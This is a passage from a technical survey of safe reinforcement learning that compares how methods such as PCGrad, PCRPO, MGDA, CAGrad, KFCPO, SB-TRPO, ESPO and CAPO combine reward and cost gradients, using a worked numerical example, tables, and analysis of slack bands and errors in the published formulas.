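$$g_r^++g_s^+=(g_r-\cos\phi\,g_s)+(g_s-\cos\phi\,g_r)=(1-\cos\phi)(g_r+g_s).$$

When two conflicting gradients have equal length, PCGrad moves in the same direction as their plain sum but takes a longer step, by a factor between 1 and 2. With a fixed learning rate, this is equivalent to raising the rate when the gradients conflict. A trust region removes this difference. A TRPO-style method multiplies the direction $d$ by $\sqrt{2\delta/(d^{\top}Fd)}$ so that the step reaches the KL bound $\delta$, and if $d$ doubles, the multiplier halves. PCRPO with equal weights therefore makes the same update with or without projection when the natural gradients have equal length.

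Yu and colleagues reach a compatible result by another route. They give conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than one step along the plain sum. The first is

$$\cos\phi\le-\frac{2\|g_1\|\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2},$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two tasks. For equal lengths the right-hand side is −1, so only exactly opposed gradients qualify. The example meets this condition easily, since −0.8 is below −0.38.

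The remaining conditions are harder to meet. The loss must curve strongly, and the step size must be at least $2/L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the total loss can change. The paper's convergence theorem for PCGrad allows a step size of at most $1/L$, so no step size satisfies both results. For small enough steps, following the plain sum of the gradients reduces the total loss fastest. PCGrad can reduce it more only where the plain sum overshoots, which trust regions are meant to prevent.

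An experiment in the same paper separates the effects of PCGrad's direction and length. On simulated robot-manipulation tasks, Yu and colleagues tested one version that used PCGrad's direction with the original length, and another that used PCGrad's length with the original direction. Both did worse than full PCGrad, and the second did much worse. Direction therefore accounts for most, but not all, of PCGrad's benefit on those tasks. A method with a trust region can get at most the part of the benefit that comes from direction.

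A simpler way to get a direction that improves both objectives is to divide each gradient by its own length before adding them. This gives $\lambda=\|g_r\|/\|g_s\|$, which always lies inside the range. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the sum is $(0.2,0.6)$. This method needs no conflict test or projection, and projecting the normalised gradients would not change the direction. However, like normalisation in general, it magnifies a safety gradient that is mostly noise.

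### The shortest combination

MGDA starts from a different aim, which is to make the smaller of the two improvements as large as possible for a step of a given length:

$$\max_{\|d\|\le1}\ \min\,(g_r\cdot d,\ g_s\cdot d).$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, show how this leads to the form in which most papers state the algorithm. One considers all averages $w\,g_r+(1-w)\,g_s$ with $w$ between 0 and 1 and takes the shortest. Geometrically, these averages form the line segment between the tips of the two gradients, and MGDA's update is the point on it closest to the origin. When the gradients conflict, that point lies strictly inside the segment, with

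$$w=\frac{\|g_s\|^2-g_r\cdot g_s}{\|g_r-g_s\|^2}.$$

In the example, $w=29/34$ and the update is $(9/34,\,15/34)$, or about $(0.26,0.44)$. At the closest point, $d$ is perpendicular to the segment, so $d\cdot(g_r-g_s)=0$ and the two improvements are equal, at $9/34$ (about 0.26) per unit of step size.

*A Scalable Min-Max Multi-Gradient Descent Method for Multi-Objective Transportation Problems* (2025) traces the idea, which predates its name, to work by Fliege and Svaiter in 2000, who balanced the worst-case improvement against a penalty on the length of the step. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) derives the shortest-combination rule from Fliege and Svaiter's version by exchanging the order of the maximum and the minimum. For networks with many tasks, *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* finds the weights with the iterative Frank-Wolfe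 method, but for two gradients the formula above is enough.

The transportation paper also warns that in constrained problems, the shortest combination of only the objectives' gradients may not be a valid direction. Safe reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by including $g_s$ in the combination. Doing so treats safety as a second objective even when the cost is far below its limit.

MGDA's equal improvements depend on the units of measurement. Recording the example task's cost in units five times as large would shrink the safety gradient to $(-0.8,0.6)$ and make MGDA move along $(0.2,0.6)$. For a step of fixed length, the gain in reward would fall from 0.51 to 0.32, even though the task would be the same. Symmetric projection also depends on units, but the normalised sum and the projected reward gradient $g_r^+$ do not.

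MGDA and PCGrad err in opposite directions when the gradients differ in length. Let $R=\|g_r\|/\|g_s\|$, the weight that the normalised sum gives to $g_s$. PCGrad multiplies this weight by

$$f=\frac{1+kR}{k+R},$$

and MGDA divides it by the same factor. Since $f$ is above 1 when the safety gradient is longer and below 1 when it is shorter, PCGrad leans towards the longer gradient and MGDA towards the shorter one. In the example $f$ is 1.16, so the weights are 0.232 and 0.172.

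This can matter for safety when the estimates are noisy. In the example, the directions that improve both objectives span 37 degrees. MGDA's direction is only 6 degrees from the edge beyond which cost rises, and symmetric projection's is 31 degrees from it. The margins would be reversed if the reward gradient were the longer one. This may well be the case in tasks with sparse costs, where symmetric projection would then have the smaller safety margin.

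MGDA's raw update is also short, with a length of about 0.51 in the example, compared with 1.75 for halved symmetric projection. Liu and colleagues observe that MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods. A trust region removes the part of this slowness that comes from the update's length.

### Projecting only one gradient

The simplest one-sided rule uses the safety gradient only to project the reward gradient. The resulting update, $g_r^+=(0.36,0.48)$, raises reward and leaves the cost unchanged to first order. No other direction gains more reward per unit of step length without raising cost. The update lies exactly on the edge of the permitted range, at $\lambda=0.16$, so a small error in the estimated safety gradient or a little curvature can make the cost rise.

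The opposite choice is to project only the safety gradient and keep the whole reward gradient, as KFCPO does. With weights $w_r+w_s=1$ the update is

$$d=w_r\,g_r+w_s\,g_s^+=(w_r,\ 3w_s).$$

The safety gradient can no longer reduce reward, but the reward gradient can still raise cost. The cost falls at the rate $g_s\cdot d=9w_s-4w_r=13w_s-4$. If $w_s$ is below $4/13$, or about 0.31, this rate is negative and the update raises cost. The threshold depends heavily on the gradients' lengths. If the reward gradient were five times as long as the safety gradient, at the same angle, $w_s$ would have to exceed about 0.92 for the cost to fall. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that their update can still oppose the safety gradient, and they rely on the weights to keep the effect small when the cost is near its limit.

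### The nearest direction that harms neither objective

Cone projection changes a preferred direction, such as the multiplier's $d_0=g_r+\lambda g_s$, as little as possible so that it harms neither objective to first order. The directions that meet this condition form a cone, bounded in the example by the directions of $g_r^+$ and $g_s^+$. If $d_0$ is inside the cone, the projection leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces $d_0$ with the nearest vector in the cone.

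Li and colleagues derive a closed form for this in COX-Q, using the covariance-weighted inner product over actions, $\langle u,v\rangle=u^{\top}\Sigma v$. With $g_s$ pointing towards lower cost, let $v_r=\langle g_r,d_0\rangle$ and $v_s=\langle g_s,d_0\rangle$. Then

$$d=\begin{cases}d_0 & \text{if } v_r\ge0 \text{ and } v_s\ge0,\\[4pt] d_0-\dfrac{v_r}{\langle g_r,g_r\rangle}\,g_r & \text{if } v_r<0,\\[8pt] d_0-\dfrac{v_s}{\langle g_s,g_s\rangle}\,g_s & \text{if } v_s<0.\end{cases}$$

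Li and colleagues also list a case in which $d_0$ harms both objectives. Their formula for it has a sign error, but the error is harmless because the case cannot occur. That case would require the squared length of $d_0$, which is $v_r+\lambda v_s$, to be negative.

For the example with ordinary inner products and $\lambda=1$, the preferred direction is the plain sum $(-3,3)$. This direction lowers reward because $v_r=-3$, so the formula changes it to $(0,3)$, which reduces cost and leaves reward unchanged.

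In general, substituting $d_0=g_r+\lambda g_s$ into the formula gives exactly $g_r^+$ when $\lambda$ is so small that $d_0$ would raise cost, and $\lambda g_s^+$ when $\lambda$ is so large that $d_0$ would lower reward. Li and colleagues introduce the rule as a way to ensure that return and cost both improve, but whenever it changes the direction, it leaves one of them unchanged to first order. They also call it Policy-MGDA, although MGDA itself would choose $(0.26,0.44)$ here and improve both.

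Once the multiplier is large enough, increasing it further no longer changes the direction. In the example, every $\lambda$ above 0.25 gives the direction $(0,1)$. A step of length 1 in that direction lowers cost by 3, compared with 5 for a step of the same length along $g_s$. The closer the gradients are to pointing in opposite directions, the less any rule that protects reward can reduce cost.

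### CAGrad

CAGrad, from Liu and colleagues, also starts from a preferred direction, the plain average $g_0$. It searches a ball around $g_0$ for the update with the best worst-case improvement:

$$\max_d\ \min\,(g_r\cdot d,\ g_s\cdot d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

When $c=0$, the direction is the average gradient, and as $c$ grows without limit, it approaches MGDA's direction. Liu and colleagues prove that for $c<1$ the method converges to a stationary point of the average loss, which neither PCGrad nor MGDA guarantees.

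In the example, reward is the worse-off objective for every $c$ below 1, so CAGrad adds a multiple of $g_r$ and gives $(-1.5+2.12c,\ 1.5)$. This still lowers reward if $c$ is under about 0.71, so a user who needs both objectives to improve at every step can't rely on CAGrad with a small $c$. The convergence result also does not transfer directly to a CMDP, where the goal is not to maximize the average of reward and negative cost, but Liu and colleagues note that another objective's gradient could replace $g_0$.

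The table compares the rules for a step of length 1, as if a trust region had fixed the length in the ordinary metric.

| Rule | Update before scaling | $\lambda$ | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient alone | (1, 0) | 0 | +1.00 | +4.00 |
| Safety projected, $w_s=0.2$ | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.125 | +0.80 | +1.40 |
| Reward projected | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.160 | +0.60 | 0 |
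| MGDA | (0.26, 0.44) | 0.172 | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| Normalised sum | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.200 | +0.32 | −1.58 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.9$ | (0.41, 1.50) | 0.208 | +0.26 | −1.84 |
| Symmetric projection | (0.18, 1.74) | 0.232 | +0.10 | −2.57 |
| Cone projection of the plain sum | (0, 3) | 0.250 | 0 | −3.00 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (−0.44, 1.50) | 0.320 | −0.28 | −4.00 |
| Plain average | (−1.50, 1.50) | 1 | −0.71 | −4.95 |

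Each rule in the table yields less reward and a lower cost than the one above it. All of them take steps of the same length in the same plane, so within the range from 0.16 to 0.25, none is better than another on both reward and cost. Which rule to choose depends on how close the policy is to its cost limit, since that determines how much reward is worth giving up to reduce cost.

### Does projection give a longer update?

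Gu and colleagues argue that projection is the more effective strategy when the gradients conflict, because the projected update $(g_r^++g_s^+)/2$ is always at least as long as the plain average. The worked example is a counterexample to the length claim, since the projected update has length 1.75 and the plain average has length 2.12.

The mistake lies in one step of the argument. Projection adds non-negative multiples of both gradients to the plain average, and Gu and colleagues infer that the result must be longer. But adding one vector to another can shorten it. Here projection adds $2g_r+0.08g_s=(1.68,0.24)$ to $(-1.5,1.5)$, which cancels most of the first component. Working out both lengths shows that the claim holds exactly when

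$$\frac{2\|g_r\|\|g_s\|}{\|g_r\|^2+\|g_s\|^2}\ge\frac{k}{2-k^2}.$$

At the example's angle, this means the longer gradient can be at most about 3.1 times as long as the shorter one. The claim therefore holds for gradients of equal length, where projection with equal weights does not change the direction. It fails when the lengths are very unequal, because projection changes the direction most in that case.

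The better reason to use symmetric projection is that it improves both objectives to first order, as proved above. Update length would be a poor reason even if the claim about it were true. In the example, the plain average is longer because of a component that lowers reward, and PCRPO bounds the KL divergence of its steps anyway.

A theorem in the PCRPO paper's appendix doesn't give a reason either. It gives a lower bound on how much a projected step improves performance, but its proof takes the gradient of performance to be $g_r+g_s$, so the bound is on the improvement in reward minus cost. Reward can fall while that difference rises. For the example gradients, the bound is 3.15 times the step size, while the paper's bound for the plain average is 6.75 times the step size. The paper states the second bound only for gradients that agree, but the derivation never uses the angle between them,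 so it applies here too.

### Is PCRPO's projection different from PCGrad's?

Gu and colleagues present their rule as an improvement on PCGrad. They describe PCGrad's update as $(g_r+g_s^+)/2$, with only the safety gradient projected, and say it may therefore still conflict with the original safety gradient. They also say that PCGrad does not handle gradients less than 90 degrees apart.

Neither statement matches the algorithm Yu and colleagues published. Its outer loop runs over all tasks, so when two gradients conflict it projects both, and the proof in the appendix includes the two-sided formula. When the angle between the gradients is under 90 degrees, PCGrad adds them unchanged, and PCRPO does the same apart from a factor of one half. Liu and colleagues' listing of PCGrad averages the projected gradients instead of adding them, which gives PCRPO's equal-weight formula. With equal weights,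 PCGrad and PCRPO compute the same direction at every angle.

The criticism is valid for one-sided projection. In the worked example, where the one-sided update is $(0.5,1.5)$, the weight of one half is enough to avoid raising cost, but it would be far too small if the reward gradient were longer than the cost gradient. Lim and Yoo repeat Gu and colleagues' account of PCGrad and then adopt the one-sided rule themselves, so the criticism applies to their method and not to PCGrad.

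PCRPO differs from PCGrad in allowing unequal weights and in projecting only when the cost is within a slack band around the limit. Gu and colleagues compare PCRPO with a variant, SCRPO, on a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to stand up. They describe SCRPO as using PCGrad's algorithm and report that PCRPO did better on both reward and safety. If SCRPO follows the formula in their analysis, the experiment compares two-sided projection with one-sided projection. If it follows the published algorithm, the projection rules differ only by a factor that the trust region removes, and PCRPO's better results must come from the slack band, the weights or chance.

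## Deciding when to switch, project or blend

The projection formulas do not depend on how close the policy is to its cost limit. Most methods therefore add a rule that uses the estimated cost $J_C$ to choose between a reward step, a safety step and a blend of the two.

### PCRPO's slack band

PCRPO blends the gradients only while the cost is inside a slack band around the limit. An upper slack $h^+\ge 0$ and a lower slack $h^-\le 0$ fix the band, which runs from $d+h^-$ to $d+h^+$. With a single constraint, each iteration of the published algorithm does the following:

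1. Fit $Q$ functions for reward and cost under the current policy, sample state-action pairs, and estimate $J_C$.
2. If the user has chosen a shrinking band, reduce both slacks a little.
3. If $J_C$ is above $d+h^+$, take one step along $g_s$ and ignore reward.
4. If $J_C$ is inside the band, compute both gradients and step along their average, after symmetric projection if they conflict.
5. If $J_C$ is below $d+h^-$, take one step along $g_r$ and ignore cost.

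The algorithm returns the last policy.

The printed listing handles infinite slacks in separate branches. With $h^+=\infty$ and $h^-=0$, the algorithm blends whenever the cost is over the limit and never takes a pure safety step. With $h^+=0$ and $h^-=-\infty$, it blends whenever the cost is under the limit and takes pure safety steps above it. The main text swaps these two cases, but the listing matches the general rule. Gu and colleagues also use finite bands with one slack at zero in their experiments, but the listing has no branch for them, so an implementation should follow the five steps above.

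### A run with a limit of 40

Suppose the limit is 40 and the slacks are +20 and −20, so the band runs from 20 to 60. The table compares PCRPO with CRPO at four costs, assuming CRPO's tolerance is small. The last two columns give the first-order effect of PCRPO's update for a step of length 1, using the previous section's gradients $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-4,3)$.

| Estimated cost | CRPO | PCRPO | Change in reward | Change in cost |
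|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Reward only | Reward only | +1.00 | +4.00 |
| 35 | Reward only | Blend | +0.10 | −2.57 |
| 50 | Safety only | Blend | +0.10 | −2.57 |
| 65 | Safety only | Safety only | −0.80 | −5.00 |

The methods differ at costs of 35 and 50. At 50, the blend seems like a good choice because it lowers the cost about half as fast as a pure safety step and loses no reward. At 35, it is harder to justify because the policy already satisfies the constraint, yet PCRPO gives up nine-tenths of the available reward to lower the cost further.

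With equal weights, symmetric projection lowers cost at every conflict, whether the policy is above or below the limit. If the gradients conflict throughout the band, the cost falls until it leaves the band at 20. Reward steps then push it back in, so it moves back and forth across 20, with half the allowance unused. The lower edge of the band thus plays the role that the limit plays in CRPO. The policy can instead stop inside the band if it reaches a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, because the blend is zero there.

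An experiment in the PCRPO paper fits this account. On a walking task with a cost limit of 40 and a fixed band of ±20 around it, Gu and colleagues report that the cost converged to "the boundary", by which they seem to mean the edge of the band. When the band shrank during training, the cost converged to the limit.

### Fixed and shrinking bands

A shrinking band removes the unused allowance by moving both edges towards the limit. The printed rule for each slack is

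$$h\leftarrow h-\frac{h}{T},$$

where $T$ is the total number of updates. Taken literally, this multiplies the slack by $1-1/T$ each time and leaves about 37 per cent of it after $T$ updates, so a band of ±20 would end at about ±7.4. Gu and colleagues describe the slack as decreasing to zero. To get that result, one would subtract a fixed amount, the initial slack divided by $T$, at every update.

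Once both slacks are zero, PCRPO takes a reward step when the cost is below the limit and a safety step when it is above, which is CRPO without a tolerance. With the linear schedule and 500 updates, a band that starts at ±20 is narrower than ±5 for the last 125 updates. PCRPO then blends mostly in the early and middle part of training and mostly switches at the end, when the policy is near the limit and the objection that switching causes oscillation applies most. Shrinking the band brings the policy closer to the limit but gives up much of the protection against switching.

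Whether that is a serious loss depends on the problem. In *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025) study switching in general constrained optimisation. Switching achieves the best possible convergence rates on several classes of problem, including non-smooth ones. Ordinary gradient descent converges faster when the problem is smooth, but Upadhyay and colleagues show that switching may not. They also design "soft" switching methods and analyse how many iterations these need. Their results give a theoretical reason to look for something more gradual than a hard switch, though they don't cover PCRPO's particular band.

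### How wide should the band be?

The band should be wide compared with the error in the cost estimate. The walking-task experiments use batches of 16,000 steps, or 16 full episodes. If the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of 20, the batch average has a standard error of 5. At a true cost of exactly 40, the estimate falls outside a ±5 band in almost a third of updates, and PCRPO switches because of noise. With a ±20 band, this would almost never happen.

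The band should also be wider than the increase in cost from one reward step. Otherwise, a step that starts just under the lower edge can jump over the whole band. In the ESPO paper, Gu and colleagues prove that a policy whose cost is at or below the band's upper edge can stay at or below it. Their proof assumes exact cost values and a step small enough not to cross the band. It also allows the algorithm to put all the weight on cost inside the band, which leaves little blending. The result does not follow for fixed weights, although equal-weight projection would usually satisfy it when the gradients conflict.

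PCRPO's experiments used different band widths, even on the same task. The main walking experiment had a band of ±5 around a limit of 40, while the slack comparison on that task used ±20. The band was ±300 around 1,200 for a humanoid standing up and ±0.25 around 0.5 for a four-legged robot. On a hopping task, the band lay entirely below the limit of 25, with a lower slack of −9.

On the walking task, training ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps (40 updates), so the early cost curve does not reflect the band's effect. The version with infinite upper slack used a KL bound of 0.05 for blended updates, while the versions with finite bands used 0.01, so the slack comparison changes the step size as well as the band.

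### KFCPO's sigmoid weights

Lim and Yoo criticise PCRPO for using the same blending ratio throughout the band and for requiring a slack size. KFCPO has no band. It gives the safety gradient a weight that rises smoothly with the cost:

$$w_s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(J_C-md)}},\qquad w_r=1-w_s.$$

The margin coefficient $m$, between 0 and 1, places the centre of the transition below the limit, and $\kappa$ sets its steepness. Lim and Yoo don't give values for either or test different ones. With illustrative values of $d=40$, $m=0.8$ and $\kappa=0.3$, the safety weight is 0.006 at a cost of 15, 0.71 at 35, 0.996 at 50 and practically 1 at 65.

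A small error in the cost estimate can change the type of update under a band, but it changes the update only a little under a curve that is gentle compared with the noise. With these settings, a standard error of 5 at a true cost of 35 moves the weight between 0.35 and 0.92. KFCPO also computes the weights once per batch of experience and reuses them for all the minibatch updates on that batch, even though the policy changes during those updates.

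Removing the band does not reduce the number of settings, since $m$ and $\kappa$ replace $h^+$ and $h^-$. The appropriate steepness $\kappa$ also depends on the units of cost. On a task with a limit of 0.5, $\kappa=0.3$ would give a safety weight of 0.47 at zero cost and 0.54 at twice the limit, so the rule would hardly respond to danger.

Where the cost settles is less obvious than the formula suggests, because KFCPO projects only the safety gradient. As the previous section showed, its update can still raise cost if the safety weight is too small. Let $R=\|g_r\|/\|g_s\|$ and $k=|\cos\phi|$. Under conflict, the first-order change in cost passes through zero at

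$$J_C=md+\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{kR}{1-k^2}.$$

The update raises cost below this turning point and lowers it above. With the illustrative settings and the example gradients, the turning point is 29.3. If the two gradients had equal lengths, it would be 34.7. With equal lengths and an angle of 170 degrees, it would be 43.6, which is over the limit. When the conflict is strong, projection leaves very little of the safety gradient to weight, so the protection weakens just when it is needed.

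In Lim and Yoo's experiments, the average cost nevertheless settled under the limit. Noise may be part of the reason, since noisy gradient estimates are rarely nearly opposed. If the cost settles too high on a new task, a smaller $m$ is worth trying.

KFCPO also has no pure safety mode. At a cost of 65, PCRPO follows the whole safety gradient, while KFCPO follows almost exactly the projected part of that gradient. For a step of fixed length, the projected part lowers cost at $\sin\phi$ times the full rate, which is 60 per cent in the example and 17 per cent at 170 degrees. The benefit is that recovery sacrifices little reward. An implementer should also check the signs, because the published pseudocode defines $g_r$ as the gradient of the return and then subtracts the blended update.

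### Other uses of the distance from the limit

Fan and colleagues use the signed distance from the limit in place of a band. Let $u_r$ and $u_s$ be the two gradients scaled to unit length, and let $u_r^+$ be $u_r$ without its component along $u_s$. Their method, BSPG, moves along

$$u_r^++\nu\,(J_C-d)\,u_s.$$

The first term raises reward at constant cost. The second lowers cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under, so the cost moves toward the limit from either side. The method has two extra settings, the strength $\nu$ and a cap on the distance. With a limit of 40 and $\nu=0.02$, the coefficient on $u_s$ would be −0.5 at a cost of 15, −0.1 at 35, +0.2 at 50 and +0.5 at 65. At a cost of 35, BSPG would therefore raise the cost toward the limit, while PCRPO reduces it further.

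KFCPO and BSPG both push harder towards safety as the cost rises. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) does the opposite, and in individual states instead of over a whole batch, by multiplying the risk signal by a gate that fades to zero once a state violates the constraints. The reasoning is that the agent can do little to correct a violation immediately, so the signal is more useful in states approaching one. Under conflict, the length of the risk gradient doesn't affect the direction of the update, and the gate only changes how much each sample contributes to that gradient. The gate suits dangers such as collisions, where prevention matters more than recovery. It seems a poor fit for a cost like energy use, which the agent can reduce at any time.

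### SB-TRPO's share of the possible cost reduction

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) addresses tasks in which any cost is a failure, so the cost limit is zero. Every update must achieve a fixed share $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. The paper calls $\beta$ the safety bias and sets it to 0.75.

The method computes two TRPO steps of full size, $\Delta_r$ for reward and $\Delta_s$ for safety, and combines them:

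$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\Delta_r+\mu\Delta_s,\qquad \mu=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\beta\,g_s\cdot\Delta_s-g_s\cdot\Delta_r}{g_s\cdot\Delta_s-g_s\cdot\Delta_r}\right).$$

This $\mu$ is the smallest weight on the safety step that achieves the required reduction. It is zero if the reward step alone lowers cost enough. Any such combination stays inside the trust region. A line search then shortens the step if it breaks the KL bound or raises the estimated cost. The formula needs no conflict test. It also avoids the metric mismatch in PCRPO and KFCPO because it is based on the effect of the actual steps.

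Wagner and colleagues use a small example to motivate a share $\beta$ below 1. Choosing action $a$ in the first state leads to a second state that yields reward, but choosing $a$ again there incurs a cost. The best policy enters the second state and then chooses another action. CPO, which corresponds to $\beta=1$, never raises the probability of entering the second state, because entering it is risky as long as the policy might choose $a$ there. With $\beta<1$, an update can use part of the trust region to make the second state safe.

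The price of the required cost reduction is easy to calculate. When $\mu$ is positive, the update changes reward by a fraction

$$1-\beta+\cos\phi$$

of what a pure reward step would gain, with $\phi$ measured in the Fisher metric. At $\beta=0.75$, reward rises only if the angle is below about 104 degrees. At the example's angle of 143 degrees the fraction is −0.55, so the update loses reward. Wagner and colleagues guarantee an increase in reward only when the safety step itself does not reduce it.

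Some of this loss comes from mixing the two steps. In the example, the mixed step is only about three-quarters as long as the trust region allows. The best update that meets the same cost requirement would lose 0.20 instead of 0.55. Wagner and colleagues derive this best update exactly but avoid using it because it is numerically fragile when the Fisher matrix is large or ill-conditioned.

They also measured the angles between actual updates and the gradients on Car Circle, a simulated driving task. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from the reward gradient. For CPO and a related method, C-TRPO, the angles were mostly around 90 degrees or more, so their updates gained no reward to first order. SB-TRPO's angles to the safety gradient were sometimes larger than the other two methods' but stayed well below 75 degrees. Its updates on this task therefore tended to improve both objectives.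 The angles probably come from the same batches as the updates, in which case noise makes this agreement look somewhat better than it is.

The results on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks match the angles. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods, all with a cost limit of zero. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO and CPO both completed 99 per cent of episodes without any cost, but SB-TRPO's average return was 7.5 and CPO's was 0.96, with the return counted as zero for any episode with a violation. On the four harder tasks, which involve pushing objects or reaching goals, 66 to 79 per cent of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of cost, compared with 77 to 93 per cent of CPO's, but CPO's returns were negative. SB-TRPO is thus a better compromise than CPO on these tasks, but its cost is still far from the target of zero. The comparison doesn't include CRPO or PCRPO, whose code is not publicly available,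 according to Wagner and colleagues.

Varying $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 traded reward against safety almost linearly, which makes $\beta$ convenient to tune. However, the rule does not include the cost limit $d$, which is a drawback for most constrained problems. In the run with a limit of 40, the rule would require the same share of cost reduction at a cost of 15 as at 65. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly support arbitrary positive limits.

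### ESPO's changing batch size

ESPO keeps PCRPO's three kinds of update and also changes how much experience it collects. If $X$ is the default batch size, the next batch has size

$$X_{t+1}=\begin{cases}X(1+\zeta^+) & \text{after a blended update with conflict},\\ X(1+\zeta^-) & \text{after any other update},\end{cases}$$

with $\zeta^+\ge0$ and $-1<\zeta^-\le0$. Pure reward and pure safety updates count as free of conflict, whatever the actual angle, so they also lead to the smaller batch. The printed pseudocode and the paper's summary of the algorithm both swap the references to the projected and unprojected blends, so an implementation should follow the paper's original definition of the three modes, which has them right.

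On a reaching task, $X$ was 16,000, $\zeta^+$ was 0.1 and $\zeta^-$ was −0.3, which gives batches of 17,600 and 11,200 steps. On the standing-up task and in the main walking experiment, $\zeta^+$ was 0 and $\zeta^-$ was −0.5. With these settings, ESPO never collected more than the default and halved the batch whenever it found no conflict, so its saving on those tasks came entirely from smaller batches, not from moving samples to the difficult updates.

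On the standing-up task, 298 of ESPO's 500 updates were for reward alone, 199 were blends and 3 were for safety alone. CRPO made 178 reward updates and 322 safety updates. Gu and colleagues conclude that ESPO spent 99.4 per cent of its updates optimising reward inside the safe region, compared with 35.6 per cent for CRPO. The ESPO figure includes the blended updates, but these all took place at or above the limit of 1,400, because the blending band ran from 1,400 to 1,700. ESPO was therefore under the limit for at most about 60 per cent of its updates, which is still better than CRPO, but by a smaller margin.

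The theoretical case for the batch rule is weak. Gu and colleagues argue that estimation errors matter more under conflict, so extra samples help more there. They assume in their proof that the error falls linearly with the batch size, whereas sampling error usually falls with its square root. The proof also requires the cosine between the gradients to be positive in an update with conflict, which contradicts the definition of conflict. The practical case is stronger, since on the standing-up task ESPO used 5.1 million samples where PCRPO used 8 million, and finished in 74 per cent of the time. A fair test would compare ESPO with PCRPO at a smaller fixed batch size, to separate the benefit of adapting the batch size from that of collecting fewer samples.

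### CAPO's second-order check

Liu, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, a student abstract from the AAAI conference, propose to predict the effect of a reward step before taking it. Above the limit, CAPO takes a pure safety step, as CRPO does. Below the limit, it estimates the change in cost from a full reward step as

$$p+\tfrac12 q,\qquad p=-g_r\cdot g_s,\qquad q=g_r^{\top}Hg_r,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the expected cost, the matrix of its second derivatives. If the result is positive, CAPO multiplies the reward step by $\min(-2p/q,\,1)$. The attraction of the idea is that curvature can make a step raise cost even when the two gradients agree, which no test based on the angle can detect.

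The printed formula works in that case but fails under ordinary conflict. The table shows three cases for a reward gradient of length 1.

| Case | $p$ | $q$ | Multiplier | Change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict, cost curves upwards | −1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Conflict, cost curves upwards | 4 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Conflict, cost curves downwards | 4 | −2 | 1 | +1 | +3 |

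In the second row, the multiplier is negative, so the update reverses direction and reduces reward. In the third, the cap leaves the step unchanged and the cost rises. One of these two outcomes occurs whenever $p$ is positive and the check finds a problem.

The check also omits the limit and tests only whether the cost would rise, although the abstract describes it as a test for violations. A test against the limit would compare $J_C+p+\tfrac12q$ with $d$. At a cost of 35 with $p=4$ and $q=2$, the predicted cost is exactly 40, which is within the limit, yet CAPO would reverse the reward step. CAPO also applies the learning rate after the check. With a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature term is 100 times smaller, relative to the first-order term, than it is in the check.

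The only experiment is on a navigation task, where CAPO broke the limit less often than CPO but earned less reward. The experiment didn't compare CAPO with CRPO, so it doesn't show that the second-order check helped. Predicting the cost of a step and comparing it with the remaining allowance is still a sensible idea, and a corrected version is worth testing properly.

### Settings, training curves and computation

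The table lists the settings each method adds and how a bad choice of each would probably show up in the reward and cost curves.

| Method | Added settings | Likely signs of a bad setting |
|---|---|---|
| PCRPO | $h^+$, $h^-$, blend weights, optional shrinking | Band too narrow: cost zigzags across the limit. Lower slack too large: cost levels off well under the limit and reward stalls. Upper slack too large: cost stays over the limit for a long time. |
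| KFCPO | $m$, $\kappa$ | Steepness too high: cost zigzags below the limit, around $md$. Too low: reward rises slowly from the start and cost responds weakly to violations. |
| SB-TRPO | $\beta$ | Too high: cost falls early and reward stays flat. Too low: reward rises but cost hardly falls. |
| ESPO | PCRPO's settings, $\zeta^+$, $\zeta^-$ | Batches too small: both curves become jagged, and the kind of update changes often. |
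| CAPO | None | Reward falls while cost is under the limit, because the check reverses steps. |

Several of these signs have other possible causes. For example, a zigzag in the cost may come from a large trust region. Recording the type of each update separately for each run makes the cause much easier to find. ESPO's curves should have the number of samples on the horizontal axis, since its updates use different amounts of data.

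The extra computation is mostly modest. PCRPO needs one gradient and one natural-gradient calculation outside its band, as CRPO does, and two of each inside it. Training times in the ESPO paper imply that PCRPO took only about 3 per cent longer than CRPO on the standing-up task. SB-TRPO needs two of each at every update, but its main version trains no critic because it estimates advantages directly from recorded returns. Wagner and colleagues report that this cuts its computation by more than a factor of ten. KFCPO computes both gradients and updates its Fisher estimates on every minibatch, recomputes the matrix decompositions every tenth minibatch, and discards any minibatch update that exceeds the KL bound. CAPO needs the product of the cost's Hessian with the reward gradient. Automatic differentiation can calculate this with about as much computation as a few extra gradients, but estimating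 second derivatives accurately from rollouts may take far more data than estimating the gradients.

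## Where the updates stop, and how to reach the cost limit

When the reward and safety gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no small step improves both objectives, and symmetric projection produces no update. Training stops there whatever the policy's cost, but the constrained problem is to find the highest reward at a cost no greater than $d$.

### Stationary points and the constrained optimum

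A point is Pareto stationary if some average of the two gradients is zero:

$$w\,g_r+(1-w)\,g_s=0\quad\text{for some } w \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

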